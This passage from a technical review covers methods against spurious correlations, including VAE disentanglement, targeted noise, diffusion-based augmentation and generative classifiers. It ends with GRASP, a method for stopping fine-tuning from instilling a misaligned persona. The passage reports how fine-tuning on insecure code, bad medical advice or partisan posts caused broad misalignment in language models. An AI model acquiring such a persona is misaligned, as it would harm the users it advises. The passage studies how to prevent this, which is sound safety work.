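The last row is close to the 75% that a model would achieve by recognising shapes perfectly. The best VAE had 32 dimensions, 8 of them in $z_1$. When $z_1$ was too large, it encoded the shape as well. Users can check the division by replacing one part with noise and decoding the result, which should change either the colour or the shape.

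The method also works when the training data contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation. On CelebA photographs with no blond men and no dark-haired women, worst-group accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 29.4% for an ordinary classifier. On chest X-rays from two sources with different rates of pneumonia, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the VAE, which did not model X-rays well enough to preserve the signs of disease.

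They also warn that a complex background is not a low-information shortcut. *Shortcut Invariance* tested Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds without exceptions to the spurious correlation and reported worst-group accuracy of 11.2%, below the 23.9% of an ordinary classifier.

*Shortcut Invariance* also found that most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappeared when the second classifier was linear or a small neural network, so Chroma-VAE had weakened the shortcut without removing it. Yang and colleagues got their best Colored MNIST result with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. If colour remains in $z_2$ at a tenth of the scale of shape, it contributes only a hundredth as much to squared distances, so this classifier nearly ignores it. A linear classifier can make up for the smaller scale by giving colour ten times the weight.

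### Making the classifier less sensitive

*Shortcut Invariance* leaves the spurious attribute in the representation and discourages the classifier from responding to it. For each latent dimension, the method calculates the absolute correlation between the encoder mean and the label, $v_j = |\text{corr}(\mu_j, y)|$. During training it adds noise in proportion:

$$\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha\, v_j\, e_j$$

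where $e_j$ is random noise with variance 1 and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The classifier $f$ has to predict the label from the noisy vector $\bar z$, and a further loss, $\|f(z) - f(\bar z)\|^2$, penalises any change in its output.

For small amounts of noise, this is approximately a penalty on the classifier's Jacobian, the list of slopes that describe how fast its output changes with each dimension. A linear classifier with weights $w_j$ makes the effect easy to calculate, because the average of the further loss is exactly

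$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2\, w_j^2$$

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases, a correlation of 0.8, and shape agrees with it in 75%, a correlation of 0.5. If each attribute had one dimension, a weight on colour would be penalised $0.8^2/0.5^2 \approx 2.6$ times as much as the same weight on shape.

The danger is that the target attribute may be the one most correlated with the label. If colour agrees with the label in only 70% of cases, its correlation is 0.4 and the penalty falls more heavily on shape. The researchers tested several levels of agreement with the same settings.

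| Colour agrees with label in training | Ordinary: usual test | Ordinary: shifted test | Targeted noise: usual test | Targeted noise: shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

In the first two rows, where shape is the better predictor, the method lowers the score on the usual test by 4 to 6 points. According to the paper, the drop is small because the noise is mild when no dimension stands out, and because the consistency loss reduces the model's sensitivity to a dimension without preventing its use.

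The VAE's representation of the digits probably helped as well. Colour had its own dimension, with a correlation of about 0.72, while shape was spread over several dimensions with low correlations. A target attribute with a single dimension would lack this protection, but the Colored MNIST results do not test that case. In the invented bird data from the start of the report, for example, the bird dimension has a correlation of 1 and the background dimension 0.9, so the bird dimension would receive the most noise.

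The method also depends on disentanglement. With a low $\beta$, the correlation spread over many dimensions and accuracy on the shifted test fell to about 10%. When the Waterbirds training set contained no exceptions, worst-group accuracy was 31.0%. It reached 87.3% when the researchers used features from a pretrained network and trained on the standard set, which includes the rare groups. The two figures are hard to compare because both the features and the training data changed.

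### Using diffusion models to fill the gaps

A more direct remedy is to create the missing images. *DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) does this by turning photographs of landbirds on land into images of waterbirds on land. The method learns a text token that represents the appearance of waterbirds, marks the bird in a photograph and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw only the marked area. This avoids having to alter the background without disturbing the bird.

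The method needs no group labels. It starts from the images on which an ordinary classifier has the lowest loss, since these nearly always show the common pairing. After redrawing the bird, it keeps an image only if the classifier's confidence in the old class has dropped below that class's average and the redrawn area contributes enough to the new class. Retraining on the enlarged dataset gave higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks. However, the filter relies on the biased classifier. If that classifier still predicts "landbird" whenever the background is land, the filter may discard a well-drawn waterbird that would have been especially useful for retraining.

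Diffusion models can also supply labels for existing images. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, train one to reconstruct images from a set of separate codes, each tending to capture one visual attribute. They train a linear classifier to do the task from these codes, then select the codes that contribute most to its confident predictions and use them to estimate each image's spurious attribute.

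With the estimated labels, a second network learns the task in one branch and the spurious attribute in another. Each branch projects out the directions that the other branch's classifier uses, and training gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. To test the estimated labels, the researchers replaced them with random labels and, separately, with true ones.

| Labels for the spurious attribute | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
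|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.3% | 68.5% |
| Estimated from the diffusion model's codes | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| True | 90.4% | 89.8% |

The estimated labels were almost as useful as the true ones on CelebA, but gave about half of the possible gain on Waterbirds. Adding groups estimated by another method raised the results to 90.8% and 91.8%. The labels' accuracy varied widely between groups. On CelebA, they were correct for 98.7% of the training images in the best group and 50.3% in the worst, which is about chance.

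Like targeted noise, this method assumes that whatever most strongly influences a biased classifier is spurious. It still uses some group labels, since Zhao and colleagues chose the final version of each network by its worst-group accuracy on validation images.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y|x)$, the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns $p(x|y)$, the probability of the input given each label, and picks the label for which this probability, weighted by how common the label is, is highest. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from diffusion models for images and from a language model for text. They trained every model from scratch and did not use group labels to choose settings.

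| Dataset | Ordinary: usual test | Generative: usual test | Ordinary: hard test | Generative: hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue samples | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The hard test measures accuracy on samples from a new hospital in the tissue case, and on the group where the classifier is least accurate in the other four cases. The generative classifiers did better on this test in all five cases, although the one for comments lost about 11 points on the usual test.

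Li and colleagues argue that the advantage arises during training. Once an ordinary classifier can label the common groups correctly from the background, its loss on those images is nearly zero, which leaves almost no gradient for learning about the birds. It then memorises the few exceptions. A generative classifier still has to model the rest of the image. Consistent with this explanation, the ordinary classifier's gradients on the common group in the comments dataset soon vanished, while the generative classifier's stayed at a similar level for common and rare groups.

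Neither model size nor any improvement in features from learning to generate text explained the difference. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds, and adding text generation to an ordinary classifier left worst-group accuracy at 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without it.

*Chroma-VAE* appears to contradict all this. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning, and their VAE with a classifier on all its latent dimensions did slightly worse than an ordinary classifier. The conflict is partly due to a difference in method. Their VAE models the images, but an ordinary classifier still makes the prediction, and nothing prevents that classifier from using colour alone.

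Colored MNIST would also mislead a perfect generative classifier. Colour and shape are independent given the label. Colour favours the matching label by 9 to 1 and shape by 3 to 1, so when they disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 for the label that matches the colour. A perfect model of $p(x|y)$ would therefore always predict that label and score 10% when the colours are reversed. In Waterbirds, the background favours one label by 19 to 1, but the bird always matches the label, so a perfect model would classify by the bird.

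Li and colleagues found the same dependence on consistency in artificial data. The label is $y = \pm 1$, the core feature is $y$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spurious feature is $yB$ in 90% of examples and $-yB$ in the rest. They used linear discriminant analysis as the generative classifier. With unlimited data, a typical core value adds $2/\sigma^2$ to the score for the correct label, and the spurious value adds or subtracts about 4.4. At $\sigma = 0.15$ the core feature adds 89, so the spurious feature hardly matters. At $\sigma = 0.6$ the core feature adds only 5.6, and the classifier would correctly label about 63% of the examples whose spurious feature is $-yB$.

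$B$ cancels out of this calculation, so making the spurious feature more conspicuous does not make the generative classifier rely on it more. An ordinary classifier that maximises its margin does rely on it more as $B$ grows. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the generative classifier outperformed the ordinary one at $\sigma = 0.15$ but did worse at $\sigma = 0.6$. They conclude that neither type is always better.

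Yang and colleagues also tested classifiers based on $p(x|y)$ on the faces with blue patches. Hair colour should be the more consistent feature there, but these classifiers did just as badly as the others. They may have represented hair too crudely to benefit from its consistency. Diffusion models are much better at modelling images, but they are slow classifiers because they have to process each image many times for every possible label.

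A generator that learns the whole image can still be biased. Like the ordinary VAEs that Shao and colleagues tested, a model that closely fits $p(x|y)$ reproduces the correlations in its training data, even if it classifies a waterbird on land correctly.

### Blocking a spurious direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a language model a spurious persona along with a task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* presents GRASP, a method that stops training from strengthening the persona. GRASP works with LoRA, a common technique that keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small update $\Delta W$ to add to it.

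The update is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients from all training examples. The paper divides the gradient of example $i$ into a spurious part and a task part:

$$g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T$$

Three assumptions make it possible to tell the parts apart without labels.

- The spurious part is coherent. In the simplest case it is $g_i^S = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top$, where $v_S$ is a pattern in the matrix's input and $u_S$ a pattern in its output. Both are the same for every example, and only the strength $\alpha_i > 0$ varies.
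- The task is complex. Its part is $g_i^T = \mu_T + \xi_i$, an average plus independent noise. The average is spread about equally over $r_T$ separate patterns, as one would expect if insecure code includes many kinds of vulnerability.
- The spurious part is surprising. Its average strength $\bar\alpha_S$ is much larger than the size of the task average, $\|\mu_T\|_F$, and than the noise that remains after averaging over $N$ examples.

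Under these assumptions, singular value decomposition of the update should find the persona first. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$, the paper's first theorem guarantees that

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2q}{\sqrt{r_T}} - \varepsilon_N$$

where $q = \|\mu_T\|_F/\bar\alpha_S$ is the strength of the task's average gradient relative to the persona's, and $\varepsilon_N$ is an error from the noise that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A left side of 1 means perfect recovery. If the persona's gradient is twice as strong as the task's and the task has 25 patterns, the guarantee is 0.8 with unlimited data. More data removes the last term but not the middle one, which depends on the task and the persona.

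GRASP trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary fine-tuning, which serves only to find $u_1$ and $v_1$ for every matrix. The second run starts again from the original model and removes one component from each gradient before using it:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The number $u_1^\top W v_1$ measures how strongly the matrix $W$ turns the input pattern into the output pattern. Suppose this number is 0.3 in the original model and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 1.5. Deleting the pattern would set the number to 0 and remove anything useful the original model did with the pattern. GRASP holds the number at 0.3, so the persona remains available but training cannot increase the model's reliance on it through that pattern.

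By a second theorem, under the same assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious gradient and at most a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the task's average gradient, or a fifth for 25 patterns. Common optimisers rescale gradients, which could let some of the blocked component back in. Very little returned in the medical experiment, where the blocked pattern's average share of the update's size fell from 0.718 to 0.015.

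The paper tests GRASP on insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter model, and on bad medical advice and right-leaning financial posts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The comparison methods delete a direction from the model's activations during or after training.

| Training data | Method | Unwanted behaviour | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% misaligned | 93.9% |
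| | Deletion during training, with labels | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| | GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% misaligned | 2.28 |
| | Deletion during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| | Deletion after training | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| | GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |
| Financial posts | Original model | 0.336 right-leaning | 1.69 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| | Deletion during training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
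| | Deletion after training | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| | GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

The code result is the strongest. The training data were meant to teach the model to write vulnerable code, so the task score is the share of code that is vulnerable. The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers; with those included, the rate fell from 59.1% to 0.0%. GRASP also did better than a version that used labelled answers to find the direction. That version's misalignment rate rose from 0.6% to 3.3% with a second pass through the data, while GRASP's stayed at zero through three passes. GRASP largely preserved the narrow behaviour, unlike Nadaf's deletion of a persona subspace during training.

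On medical advice, the task score measures how closely the model follows the instructions behind the training data, from 0 to 5. GRASP matched ordinary fine-tuning on this score, while deletion during training scored higher than GRASP but left more misalignment. The misalignment rates are also small, so a fall from 2.7% to 0.5% of 800 answers is a drop from roughly 22 misaligned answers to 4.

On financial posts, GRASP cut the political shift from 0.137 to 0.061, leaving about 45% of it. The score for financial content, also on a scale from 0 to 5, was higher after GRASP than after ordinary fine-tuning but well below the original model's. Fine-tuning on these posts made the advice worse with every method tested, so this is a weak test of whether GRASP preserves a useful skill.

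The guarantee is uninformative when the spurious part is too weak. If the persona's gradient is half as strong as the task's and the task has only four patterns, the bound is −1, which any two directions satisfy. The paper's example is insecure code written for teaching. Earlier researchers had found that the same kind of code did not cause broad misalignment when the request stated an educational purpose. A helpful teacher is an unsurprising persona for a chatbot, so there is no reason to expect it to dominate the update.

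The paper describes this lack of a conclusion as an advantage, because the theorem then doesn't falsely identify a spurious attribute. But the algorithm still returns a top pair of singular vectors and blocks it. If the task is simple and its gradient strong, that pair may represent the task itself, even when the first singular value is much larger than the second. The paper suggests inspecting the top vectors and using knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove them.
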